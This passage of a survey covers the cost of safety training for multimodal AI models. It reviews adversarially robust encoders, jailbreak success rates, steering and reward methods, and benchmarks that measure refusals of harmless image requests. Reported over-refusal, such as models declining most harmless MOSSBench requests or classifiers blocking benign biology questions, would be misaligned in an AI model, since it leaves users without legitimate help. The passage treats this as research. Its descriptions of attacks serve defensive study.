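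Malik and colleagues tuned the model with AdvXLCLIP-L at 4/255. Its average on ordinary questions fell from 51.9 to 49.4, but rose from 25.9 to 30.2 under the strongest attack. For captions, the average fell from 96.1 to 92.1 on ordinary pictures and rose from 41.6 to 43.5 under attack. The tuning therefore improves overall performance only if more than about 36% of pictures are manipulated for questions, or about 68% for captions. Few uses of a multimodal model would come near either figure, so the robust encoder alone is the better choice for most purposes.

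The studies differ on whether to keep training the encoder during this stage. *Double Visual Defense* trained it at a twentieth of the normal learning rate. Malik and colleagues kept it frozen, and found that training it lowered the average captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

Adversarial tuning failed on an ordinary encoder. In tests by Malik and colleagues, the model's average captioning score on ordinary pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its average question-answering score from 54.5 to 36.5, yet it still scored about zero under the strongest attack. *Double Visual Defense* reports that its own attempt produced "a completely crashed model".

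A low score on a perception task does not by itself show that the encoder has lost detail. In this case the encoder was frozen, so it sent the language model the same features for an ordinary picture as before the tuning. TextVQA still fell from 42.9 to 24.5, a bigger drop than FARE caused, and all of that loss arose after the encoder. The attacks could probably turn an ordinary encoder's features into almost anything, so the language model may have learned to rely less on the picture and more on guessing.

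### Costs these comparisons could miss

Neither study includes an ordinary encoder that matches the robust one in design, data and training length. ΔCLIP had a larger network, a newer image dataset and extra model-written captions, any of which could raise its scores. An ordinary encoder with the same advantages might score well above 46.1 on TextVQA, and robustness would then lower the score by more than one point. AdvXLCLIP-L matches ordinary CLIP in size but not in data. Training a matched ordinary encoder would take less computation than training ΔCLIP, since adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training, according to *Double Visual Defense*.

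Tests on clear photographs also don't show how poorly some robust encoders handle fog and low contrast. *Robust-LLaVA* measured how far captioning scores on COCO fell between the mildest and most severe versions of various distortions. In fog, the score fell by 14% with the ordinary encoder, 57% with AdvXL-G and 84% with FARE. With reduced contrast, it fell by 31%, 96% and 94%, respectively. Yin and colleagues had found a similar weakness to fog in small, adversarially trained classifiers. AdvXL-G handled fine-grained damage well, and heavy JPEG compression lowered its score by only 2%, compared with 11% for the ordinary encoder. Because AdvXL-G had extra ImageNet training, these results don't show whether AdvXLCLIP or ΔCLIP shares its weakness to fog.

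Giving LLaVA an ordinary encoder, CLIP, alongside the robust AdvXL-G recovers accuracy on clean images but reduces robustness. With both encoders, LLaVA scored 46.2 on TextVQA, far above the 24.3 it got with AdvXL-G alone. Under attack at 4/255, however, it scored 9.0 with both encoders and 16.0 with AdvXL-G alone, because the attacker only needs to fool the weaker encoder.

Adding random noise to each picture before passing it to an ordinary LLaVA worked better. Malik and colleagues found that this raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, with little loss on ordinary pictures. The noise seems to disrupt the attacker's changes, as it raised the similarity between the features of attacked and clean pictures from 0.53 to 0.71. The protection held against an attacker who knew about the noise and planned for it, but not against one who could adapt fully to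 the defence, whereas the protection from robust encoders doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance.

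## Training methods reported to keep both safety and accuracy

Several training methods reportedly make multimodal models safer with little or no loss of accuracy. The best evidence is for training on safety examples that teach a model to describe a picture and reason about the risk before it responds. After InternVL2.5-8B was trained mostly on such examples, its average score over five visual benchmarks rose slightly, from 60.5 to 61.3, but it also refused more harmless requests on MOSSBench (20%, up from 6%). Most of the other studies don't report a refusal rate for harmless requests, and few test truthfulness.

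### Reasoning before the refusal

After comparing eight methods, Zhang and colleagues introduced their own, reasoning-enhanced safety alignment (RESA). They gave GPT-4o the pictures, requests and target responses from VLGuard and had it write reasoning to precede each response. For a harmful request, the reasoning covers what could go wrong, and the original refusal follows unchanged. The new target for the request about hurting a flatmate might begin by explaining the reason for the refusal, which is that the user wants to injure someone and there is a knife on the counter.

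Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on the safety data alone, once with plain answers and once with reasoning, to isolate the effect of the format.

| Task | Original | Plain answers | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic world understanding | 66.9 | 66.05 | 70.03 |
| Advanced cognitive inference | 61.27 | 50.79 | 54.97 |
| Image questions with extra instructions | – | 7.00 | 12.75 |
| Jailbreaks with text in an image | 56.92 | 100.00 | 99.75 |
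| Jailbreaks with image and text | 22.41 | 99.90 | 98.91 |
| Jailbreaks with text | 6.25 | 100.00 | 98.75 |

Reasoning raised all three truthfulness scores and barely weakened resistance to jailbreaks. On advanced inference, it prevented 40% of the loss, less than the 56% that 2,000 ordinary examples had prevented with plain answers. A stronger model wrote the added passages, which also describe the images. Some of the benefit may come from this extra description rather than from reasoning about risk.

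The next table also includes the scores for the whole benchmark. "General examples" are 10,000 ordinary examples from the training data of LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, to which GPT-4o added reasoning in the same way.

| Version | Inherent | Misguided | Unusual inputs | Attacks | Jailbreaks | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.06 | 48.41 | 74.12 | 28.45 | 37.37 | 48.45 |
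| VLGuard | 47.95 | 38.75 | 75.54 | 34.44 | 97.63 | 67.40 |
| RESA, safety data only | 44.69 | 31.65 | 66.71 | 33.81 | 99.14 | 65.25 |
| the same, with FARE | 41.73 | 32.63 | 59.83 | 76.04 | 98.97 | 69.66 |
| RESA, with general examples | 54.45 | 40.19 | 65.38 | 36.14 | 98.66 | 66.29 |
| the same, with FARE | 45.23 | 37.30 | 56.47 | 75.96 | 97.68 | 68.00 |

After training on safety data only, the model's inherent truthfulness score was 9 points below the original model's, even though basic understanding had improved. The score averages four tasks: basic understanding, advanced inference, image questions with extra instructions, and factual questions in text. The combined score on the last two must therefore have fallen from about 88 points to 54.

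Adding the general examples raised the inherent score to 54.45, slightly above the original model's 54.06. Zhang and colleagues see this as support for the reasoning format, but the VLGuard model they compare it with was also trained on fewer general examples (5,000 instead of 10,000), which came from an older dataset and had no text from GPT-4o. The number of examples probably matters least, since going from 5,000 to 10,000 raised the plain-answer model's score on advanced inference by only 0.6 points. Training on the same 10,000 examples without the reasoning would show how much the format contributes.

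The recovery is also incomplete. On unusual inputs, RESA with general examples scored almost 9 points below the original model, although plain VLGuard had caused no loss there. The misguided score stayed at 40.19, below the baseline of 48.41, though that baseline is doubtful. None of the ten scores measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Replacing the vision encoder with FARE lowered the inherent score by 9.2 points, from 54.45 to 45.23, which is close to the 8.5 points the original model lost with FARE. Zhang and colleagues replaced the encoder after training, so a mismatch with the language model may add to the loss. Reasoning can't restore detail that FARE's features leave out. The version with the best overall average, 69.66, has the lowest inherent score in the table, because most of the ten scores increase with refusals or resistance to attacks.

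### Rewriting the refusal itself

RESA keeps VLGuard's original refusals, but Ding and colleagues replaced them with safe responses written by a larger multimodal model, which first analysed why each of VLGuard's 2,000 harmful inputs was unsafe. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks (MMStar, MMMU and MMT-Bench) before and after training with the old and new responses. The last three columns show how often the model responded suitably to safe cases in MSSBench, where the same request can be safe with one picture and unsafe with another.

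| Model | Accuracy, original | Old refusals | New responses | Safe cases, original | Old refusals | New responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 57.5 | 46.3 | 54.7 | 99.2 | 64.4 | 91.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 59.3 | 57.7 | 58.2 | 99.7 | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 64.1 | 44.5 | 60.8 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 97.7 |

The new responses prevented most of the loss in Qwen2-VL and MiMo-VL. MiMo-VL's training examples included reasoning before both the old and the new responses. With the old refusals, much as in RESA, its accuracy still fell by almost 20 points, compared with 3 points with the new responses. For this model at least, adding reasoning before a stock refusal did not protect accuracy.

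### Examples that combine two pictures

In the same paper, which appeared at ICLR 2026, Ding and colleagues introduced the Multi-Image Safety dataset (MIS). Each example has two pictures, and the harm can come from their combination. For example, a picture of a camera and a picture of a bedroom are harmless separately, but together they can suggest secret filming. The target response identifies what is in both pictures, explains the danger the request creates, and gives safe advice. The training set has 4,000 of these examples, and Ding and colleagues added 500 ordinary ones.

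Training on responses that name the contents of both pictures could avoid the usual loss of accuracy in two ways. It gives the model practice at recognizing objects, which a stock refusal doesn't. The responses also vary, so the model can't learn to produce the same sentence whenever it sees a picture. On one part of the MIS test set, the trained InternVL2.5 gave a reasoned warning in 99.3% of cases and a short refusal in 0.4%. However, the training requests have dangerous wording, so a model could still learn to detect harm from the text alone.

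| Benchmark | Original InternVL2.5 | MIS alone | MIS and 500 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Bench (basic visual perception) | 73.11 | 72.91 | 73.31 |
| MMStar | 62.87 | 62.47 | 63.13 |
| MMMU | 54.33 | 54.78 | 55.00 |
| MuirBench (several images) | 51.35 | 51.54 | 54.15 |
| MMT-Bench (several images) | 60.70 | 60.95 | 60.92 |
| Average | 60.47 | 60.53 | 61.30 |

The average rose by 0.83 points, but two thirds of that comes from MuirBench, and almost all of MuirBench's gain appeared only when the 500 ordinary examples were added. The other gains are tiny, such as 0.67 points on MMMU, which is six questions out of 900. The middle column is more informative because it shows no loss from training on 4,000 safety examples alone. But InternVL2.5 is an easy case, since plain VLGuard refusals had lowered its benchmark scores by at most 2 points. The same result on Qwen2-VL, which had lost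 much more, would be stronger evidence.

Ding and colleagues write that the method preserves general ability without any trade-off. This holds for the five benchmarks, though none of them is a dedicated test of hallucination or misleading questions. Over-refusal did get worse, with refusals on MOSSBench rising from 5.7% to 20.3%, still far below VLGuard's 87.3%. The share of safe MSSBench cases that the model handled well fell from 99.7% to 87.7%, while its score on the unsafe cases rose from 3% to 40%.

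### Helpfulness under a safety limit

Another approach is to make a model as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, trained two separate models to score responses, one for helpfulness and one for harm. They used a new dataset, BeaverTails-V, which judges the two qualities separately for each pair of responses. If $R(y,x)$ is the helpfulness of response *y* to input *x* and $C(y,x)$ is its harm, with values above zero counting as unsafe, the goal is

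$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0$$

In practice, training solves a related problem:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average helpfulness and harm. The multiplier λ sets the penalty for harm, rising while average harm is above the limit and falling once it is below.

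Suppose one response has a helpfulness of 2 and a harm of 1, and another has a helpfulness of 1.5 and a harm of −0.5. Each response's score is its helpfulness minus λ times its harm. With λ = 0, the first response scores higher. With λ = 1, the first scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the second scores 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so training favours the safer response. Limiting average harm is weaker than the original goal because some responses can exceed the limit while the average stays within it.

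Ji and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each trained model's responses with those of the original. A win rate of 50% means no change. The table gives average win rates on three safety datasets, with helpfulness first and safety second.

| Model | Safety limit | PPO for safety only | DPO for safety only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 72 / 64 | 40 / 87 | 41 / 77 |
| Qwen2-VL | 64 / 72 | 40 / 79 | 58 / 75 |
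| LLaVA-1.6 | 67 / 66 | 53 / 63 | 41 / 66 |

The method improved both safety and helpfulness in all three models. Training for safety alone usually made responses less helpful, though DPO improved both in Qwen2-VL. When the multiplier λ was fixed rather than adjustable, the results depended heavily on its value, and in extreme cases the model produced gibberish.

The paper's summary reports a 34.2% improvement in safety. That figure matches an average win rate of 67%, which is 34% higher than 50%, so it does not mean 34% fewer unsafe responses.

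The main results include no standard visual benchmark, truthfulness test or over-refusal test. GPT-4o rated the helpfulness of responses to requests from safety datasets, so a model could score higher on this measure and still get worse at reading text in images.

### A fixed series of written checks

Xu, He and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning a stricter form in *SaFeR-ToolKit*. Before answering, the model writes a series of named checks, first on what the picture shows, then on the user's intent and the relevant rules, and finally on whether and how to answer. Xu and colleagues call these checks virtual tools, but they are only text.

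Training had three stages, with SFT on 6,000 examples, DPO on about 18,600 pairs, and reinforcement learning on 6,000 more requests. In the last stage, the model writes four responses to each request, and training favours those with above-average rewards:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} R_j$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for response *i*. Most of the reward comes from a larger model's ratings of safety, helpfulness, success at the task and the quality of the checks. A response with a low safety rating earns little for its content, however useful it is.

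The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. TIS is an earlier safety dataset that also includes written reasoning. The last two rows show how often a GPT-5-mini judge gave top marks to responses on five safety tests.

| Test | Original | SaFeR-ToolKit | TIS | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 67.6 | 65.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| MMMU | 51.1 | 49.9 | 45.0 | 30.4 |
| MMStar | 60.6 | 60.3 | 52.4 | 49.9 |
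| MM-Vet | 67.5 | 71.5 | 57.9 | 40.0 |
| POPE | 85.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Average of the five | 66.4 | 66.8 | 57.4 | 52.0 |
| Top marks for safety | 53.2 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 68.7 |
| Top marks for helpfulness | 52.9 | 80.8 | 61.5 | 8.4 |

SaFeR-ToolKit kept the 7-billion-parameter model's average score about level, with gains on MM-Vet and POPE offsetting small losses on the other three benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model's average rose slightly, with small losses only on MathVista and MMMU. TIS lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average by 9 points and the 3-billion-parameter model's by more than 10, so having a model write out its reasoning doesn't reliably prevent a loss.

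SaFeR-ToolKit's better results are harder to explain. Its training data mixed safety examples with general reasoning tasks, which may account for some of the difference. The larger model already averaged 66.8 after SFT alone, so the later stages are not the reason it kept its accuracy.

Other results suggest that the checks mainly improve safety and aren't what made the responses useful. When Xu and colleagues removed them from the SFT stage of the smaller model, the share of top marks for safety fell from 65.9% to 40.1%, while the share for helpfulness stayed near 51%. Removing only the checks on the picture lowered safety by 1 point and raised helpfulness by 3.

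POPE measures one part of truthfulness, but the gain there is weak evidence that the checks helped, because VLGuard's plain refusals raised the score by the same amount. The main results don't include a separate over-refusal rate. The helpfulness scores are indirect evidence that the model didn't simply refuse more, especially on MSSBench, where they rose from 38% to 85%.

### Steering a finished model

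Reasoning can also make a model less safe. R1-Onevision is Qwen2.5-VL with further training in step-by-step reasoning. Attacks from the Hades benchmark succeeded against it 69% of the time, compared with 19% for Qwen2.5-VL. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, a method meant to reverse this without retraining. SafeThink uses a separate safety model to score each reasoning step. If a score falls below a threshold, SafeThink discards the step and inserts "Wait, think safely" before the model continues.

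SafeThink reduced the average success rate of attacks on several reasoning models from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on MathVista stayed at 63.5%. Shortening or removing the reasoning lowered MathVista accuracy by 9 to 11 points, and attacks still succeeded about 31% of the time. SafeThink usually needed to intervene only in the first one to three reasoning steps.

MathVista is the only ordinary task in the main results, and its mathematics problems are unlikely to trigger the safety model by mistake because they rarely look dangerous. The main results include no test of truthfulness or over-refusal. Ghosal and colleagues also chose the inserted phrase using held-out requests from the same four attack benchmarks, so SafeThink may work less well on other kinds of attack.

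Methods that leave the weights unchanged can make a model much safer with little effect on ordinary tasks, as ECSO and ETA did on LLaVA-1.5. Such methods work well only if they can identify which requests need intervention. Otherwise, they can also block safe requests. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) used refusal directions taken from text to steer models that were processing images. Stronger steering made Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 refuse more safe images as well as more unsafe ones, and lowered accuracy on a general benchmark. Steering at one layer of Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images.

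The cause seems to be that any picture, safe or not, can move a model's activations towards refusal. This could also help explain why Qwen2-VL refused so many harmless requests paired with a blank image after VLGuard training. D'Incà and colleagues' method, MARS, first subtracts the average activations for plain coloured images, then steers the model only if what remains points towards refusal. They report that this made five models safer while preserving their utility.

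### A formula for the safety tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the cost of safety training precisely. Let $J_r(\theta)$ be the average score on harmless reasoning tasks of a model with weights θ, and let $\theta_0$ be its weights before safety training. The safety tax is

$$T_r(\theta;\theta_0) = \big[\,J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\,\big]_+$$

where $[z]_+$ is *z* if *z* is positive and zero otherwise. The main experiments used text-only reasoning models, from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so they provide no evidence about images. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average over five tests fell from 65.50 to 64.82, a tax of 0.68 points. The 14-billion-parameter model's average rose, so its tax was zero.

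The tax depends on which tasks go into the average. By this definition, RESA with general examples has no tax on the inherent truthfulness score but a tax of 8.7 points on unusual inputs. SaFeR-ToolKit has no tax on the average of its five benchmarks but a tax of 2.4 points on MathVista. The formula also doesn't distinguish between a model that refuses a question and one that can no longer answer it.

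SAVeR² tries to avoid the tax by correcting each training update. It computes one gradient for the safety loss, $g_s$, and one for the reasoning loss, $g_r$. If their inner product is negative, the safety update would make reasoning worse, so the method removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

For example, if $g_r$ is (1, 0) and $g_s$ is (−1, 2), the inner product is −1 and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2). The correction removes the part of the safety update that opposes reasoning and keeps the part that doesn't affect reasoning.

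Sun and colleagues write that this effectively eliminates the tax, but their proof covers only the first-order effect of each update, so smaller errors can still add up over many updates. The method also protects only the abilities measured by the chosen reasoning examples. With the correction, the 7-billion-parameter model still fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The correction had a modest effect. Without it, the model scored 32.5, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 93.1 to 90.6.

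Unlike most of these studies, this one measured over-refusal directly. Averaged over three tests, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests before safety training and 47.7% after. The rate after training was 22.3% when the training included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The tax formula doesn't include this increase because it covers only reasoning tasks.

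## Released models and their refusals of harmless image requests

When Zhang and colleagues ranked 30 released models, the more capable ones also tended to be more trustworthy. The ranking doesn't show that safety training leaves capability intact, because it includes no model both before and after such training. In tests with harmless image requests that look risky, released models of 2024 declined from under 1% to 76% of the requests. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 declined less than 1% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's system card that month gave a separate refusal rate for harmless requests with images.

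### Capability and trustworthiness across 30 models

Zhang and colleagues measured capability with MME and MMBench, two general visual benchmarks, and trustworthiness with the average of the ten MultiTrust-X scores. The two measures had a correlation of 0.69, so differences in capability account for about half of the variation in trustworthiness (0.69² ≈ 0.48).

Seven of the models were proprietary. GPT-4 with vision, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first through fourth, and the other three ranked 7th, 11th and 12th. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 ranked 26th.

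Such a correlation can exist even when safety training reduces accuracy. Suppose three developers each give their model safety training that raises its safety score by 15 points and lowers its accuracy by 5 points.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 50 | 65 |
| C | 90 | 85 | 70 | 85 |

A ranking of released models contains only the "after" scores. In this example, those scores correlate perfectly even though every model lost 5 points. A developer with more money can build a better model and also spend more on its safety, which is enough to make quality and safety rise together.

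After VLGuard training, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 67.40, just above the 66.29 of Phi-3.5-Vision, the highest-ranked open model. That average would have moved LLaVA-1.5 from 26th place to 5th, even though its inherent truthfulness score fell to one of the lowest on the list. The scores for released models and for the eight methods may not be fully comparable, however. Zhang and colleagues also attribute Phi-3.5-Vision's rank to safety training before its release.

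Refusals also helped the leading models. Proprietary models such as GPT-4 with vision and Claude 3 refused to describe 69.5% of sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable images on average, while most open models refused none.

### Harmless requests that look risky

MOSSBench, the 300-request test on which VLGuard caused so many refusals, was the first benchmark of this kind for images. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MOSSBench*, divided it equally among three situations:

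- exaggerated risk, where something in the picture only seems dangerous, such as a model dinosaur in a zoo exhibit
- negated harm, where the picture opposes the harm it shows, such as a poster against domestic violence
- counterintuitive interpretation, where only an unlikely reading is harmful, as when a girl holds a parrot and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage"

They tested 20 models. For some of these, the table gives the percentage of requests that each declined, as judged by people. "API" means access through the developer's programming interface instead of its website.

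| Model | Exaggerated risk | Negated harm | Unlikely reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, website | 46 | 95 | 88 | 76.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, API | 4 | 44 | 44 | 30.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, API | 56 | 76 | 64 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, API | 30 | 31 | 43 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4 with vision, API | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6.7 |

Claude 3 Opus declined more than twice as often on the website as through the API. Li, Zhou and colleagues suspect that the website has stricter policies and extra filters. If so, much of the 76% refusal rate came from outside the model.

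MOSSBench also tested harmful versions of its requests, and models that declined more of these tended to decline more of the harmless ones. The paper concluded that safer models are more oversensitive. GPT-4 with vision is a large exception, since it came first in the MultiTrust-X ranking and declined 2% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, while Claude 3 Sonnet came fourth and declined 65%.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a larger study of 21 open text-only models, found no such relationship. The correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones was −0.03, though with only 21 models the true correlation could still be about 0.4 in either direction. Individual results show that a model that refuses fewer harmless requests does not necessarily comply with more harmful ones. On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B declined 0.8% of harmless requests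 and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones, whereas Airavata-7B declined 41% and complied with 12%.

Some needless refusals begin when a model misperceives the picture. Li, Zhou and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe the pictures from 30 requests that had triggered refusals. About 35% of the descriptions were wrong; for example, a toy gun was described as a real one. When the risk was exaggerated, the models often stopped refusing once they were given a correct description written by a person. In the other two situations, they usually still refused, even when told what the picture showed and what the user wanted. The sample is small, but it suggests that poor vision can make a model refuse more, as well as answer less accurately.

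The ideal refusal rate on MOSSBench may not be zero, because a majority of reviewers thought that 9% of its requests could not be answered without harmful content. Measured rates also vary between studies. Li, Zhou and colleagues measured 8% for GPT-4o through the API, but *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) reports 21.3%, along with 34.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The studies may have used different versions of the model and judged refusals differently.

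*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* also compares one model before and after safety training. The method, SAFE-PRO, teaches a model to ask about the user's purpose when a request is unclear, such as a vague instruction with a picture of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner. The original model declined 24.6% of the 300 requests in MOSSBench. It declined 33.5% after training without a penalty for needless refusals and 19.7% after training with one. The improvement over the original is only about 15 requests, but the 14-point gap between the two trained versions is good evidence that the penalty reduces refusals.

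Automatic scoring can exaggerate over-refusal as well. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) scores answers to VLGuard's harmless questions using VLGuard's list of refusal phrases. The list includes "self-care" and "harm reduction", which can easily occur in a useful answer, so the paper treats its refusal rates as upper limits. A refusal can also be reasonable if the question is faulty. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on flawed inputs, therefore counts unfounded refusals of valid inputs separately. On the flawed inputs, its three judge models gave refusals almost the same marks as requests for clarification.

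### A blank image changes the threshold

Ding and colleagues found that a blank image raised refusals in Qwen2-VL after VLGuard training, but it lowers them in some other models. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful text requests to 17 open models, with and without a plain white image. Five of the models could run with reasoning on or off, making 22 settings in all. The requests came from OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that text models tend to refuse, so the refusal rates are much higher than in everyday use.

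Adding the blank white image clearly changed refusal rates in 17 settings, raising them in 10 and lowering them in 7. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of harmless requests sent as plain text and 74.1% of them with the image. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the rate rose from 50.3% to 77.6% in the standard version but fell from 50.8% to 27.8% in the version that reasons before answering. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image, so the effect seems to come from the presence of an image rather than its content.

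To separate caution from judgement, Zhang, Feng and colleagues used signal detection theory. It treats a model as if it placed each request on a scale of apparent risk and refused everything above a threshold. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model declines and *F* the share of harmless ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so a share of 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The separation $d'$ is larger when the model better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. The threshold *c* is lower when the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

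For Qwen3-VL-2B with text alone, *F* is 0.400 and *H* is 0.901, which gives *z* values of −0.25 and 1.29 and a threshold of −0.52. With the white image, *F* is 0.741 and *H* is 0.968, and the threshold falls to −1.25. The model became much more cautious, and its separation fell a little, from about 1.5 to 1.2.

The study includes two versions of LLaVA-1.5 that Zong and colleagues released, one trained on filtered visual data without VLGuard and one trained with VLGuard mixed in. The last column below is calculated from the published refusal rates using the formula.

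| Version | Input | Harmless declined | Harmful declined | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without VLGuard | text only | 20.9% | 61.8% | 1.1 |
| Without VLGuard | blank image | 4.8% | 29.3% | 1.1 |
| With VLGuard | text only | 56.8% | 87.2% | 1.0 |
| With VLGuard | blank image | 71.9% | 95.4% | 1.1 |

With an image attached, the version with VLGuard refused 15 times as many harmless requests as the version without it, but was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. So on these requests, VLGuard helped only by making the model refuse more readily. The model may distinguish them better when requests resemble VLGuard's own examples, since OR-Bench consists of text requests to which the image adds nothing.

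### Refusal rates that developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives refusal rates for requests that touch on sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table compares these rates with how often each model avoided helping with harmful requests, both in percent. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidance.

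| Model | Harmless declined, API | Harmless declined, claude.ai | Harmful handled safely, API | Harmful handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0 | 0.34 | 94.67 | 99.53 |
| Opus 5 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 96.34 | 98.54 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 1.54 | 96.67 | 99.20 |
| Fable 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 96.94 | 99.54 |

The weights are the same in both settings, so the difference comes from the system prompt. It made all four models safer and slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, safe handling of harmful requests rose by almost 5 points, while needless refusals rose by only about a third of a point. A cautious instruction evidently doesn't always cause the heavy abstention that Gupta and Chakraborty saw in Qwen3-VL, although they instructed the model to decline whenever the visual evidence was unclear.

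Anthropic gives no separate rate for requests with images, and no rate for the same model before safety training. The harmless requests may also be too easy to show differences between the newest models, since most of the rates are close to zero. Comparisons between models can still reveal a trade-off. In Anthropic's coding tests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also declined more harmless ones.

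These rates also leave out the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside the model to block risky topics, so users can get many refusals even though the model itself almost never refuses. Outside testers of Fable 5 often triggered these classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that about 8% of the testing company Artificial Analysis's tasks were passed from Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic later retrained its biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests.

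OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) states that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats, and that it handles harmful requests more safely. It shows this comparison in a chart and gives no refusal rate in the text. Its image tests use only disallowed requests and measure how often the response is safe, so a model that declined every image request would get a perfect score. Here too, the comparison is with earlier models, not with the same model before safety training.

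### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

With GPT-5, OpenAI changed what its safety training rewards. Earlier training taught a model to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose among a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer the reward

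$$r = h \cdot s$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both from 0 to 1. An answer can count as helpful either because it does what the user asked or because it offers a useful alternative.

OpenAI's policy allows broad overviews of common car theft methods but not detailed instructions. Suppose a detailed answer to a question about car theft methods scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview scores 0.7 and 1. The reward is the product of the two scores, so the detailed answer and the refusal each get 0.1 and the overview gets 0.7. A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. The method of Ji and colleagues limits only average harm, so it is less strict about single answers.

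In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, data and amount of safety training, one with refusals and the other with safe completions. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 ChatGPT requests related to illegal behaviour. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's.

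The gain on harmless requests was smaller than those figures suggest. On a four-point scale graded by a model, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous requests and by more than a point for malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious requests comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. None of these comparisons includes results for images, so they don't show whether the method prevents a loss of visual accuracy.

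*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested safe completion with images in 18 released models. Every prompt was "Describe the image." The image showed text, either a harmful request or a harmless version of it, such as a question about making a cake instead of a bomb. For harmful text, the ideal response described the image and warned about its content without repeating the dangerous part. The table shows some of the results in percent.

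| Model | Harmless text, declined | Harmful text, declined | Harmful text, safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 70.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1 | 14.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 13.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7 | 70.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5 | 20.9 | 2.8 |

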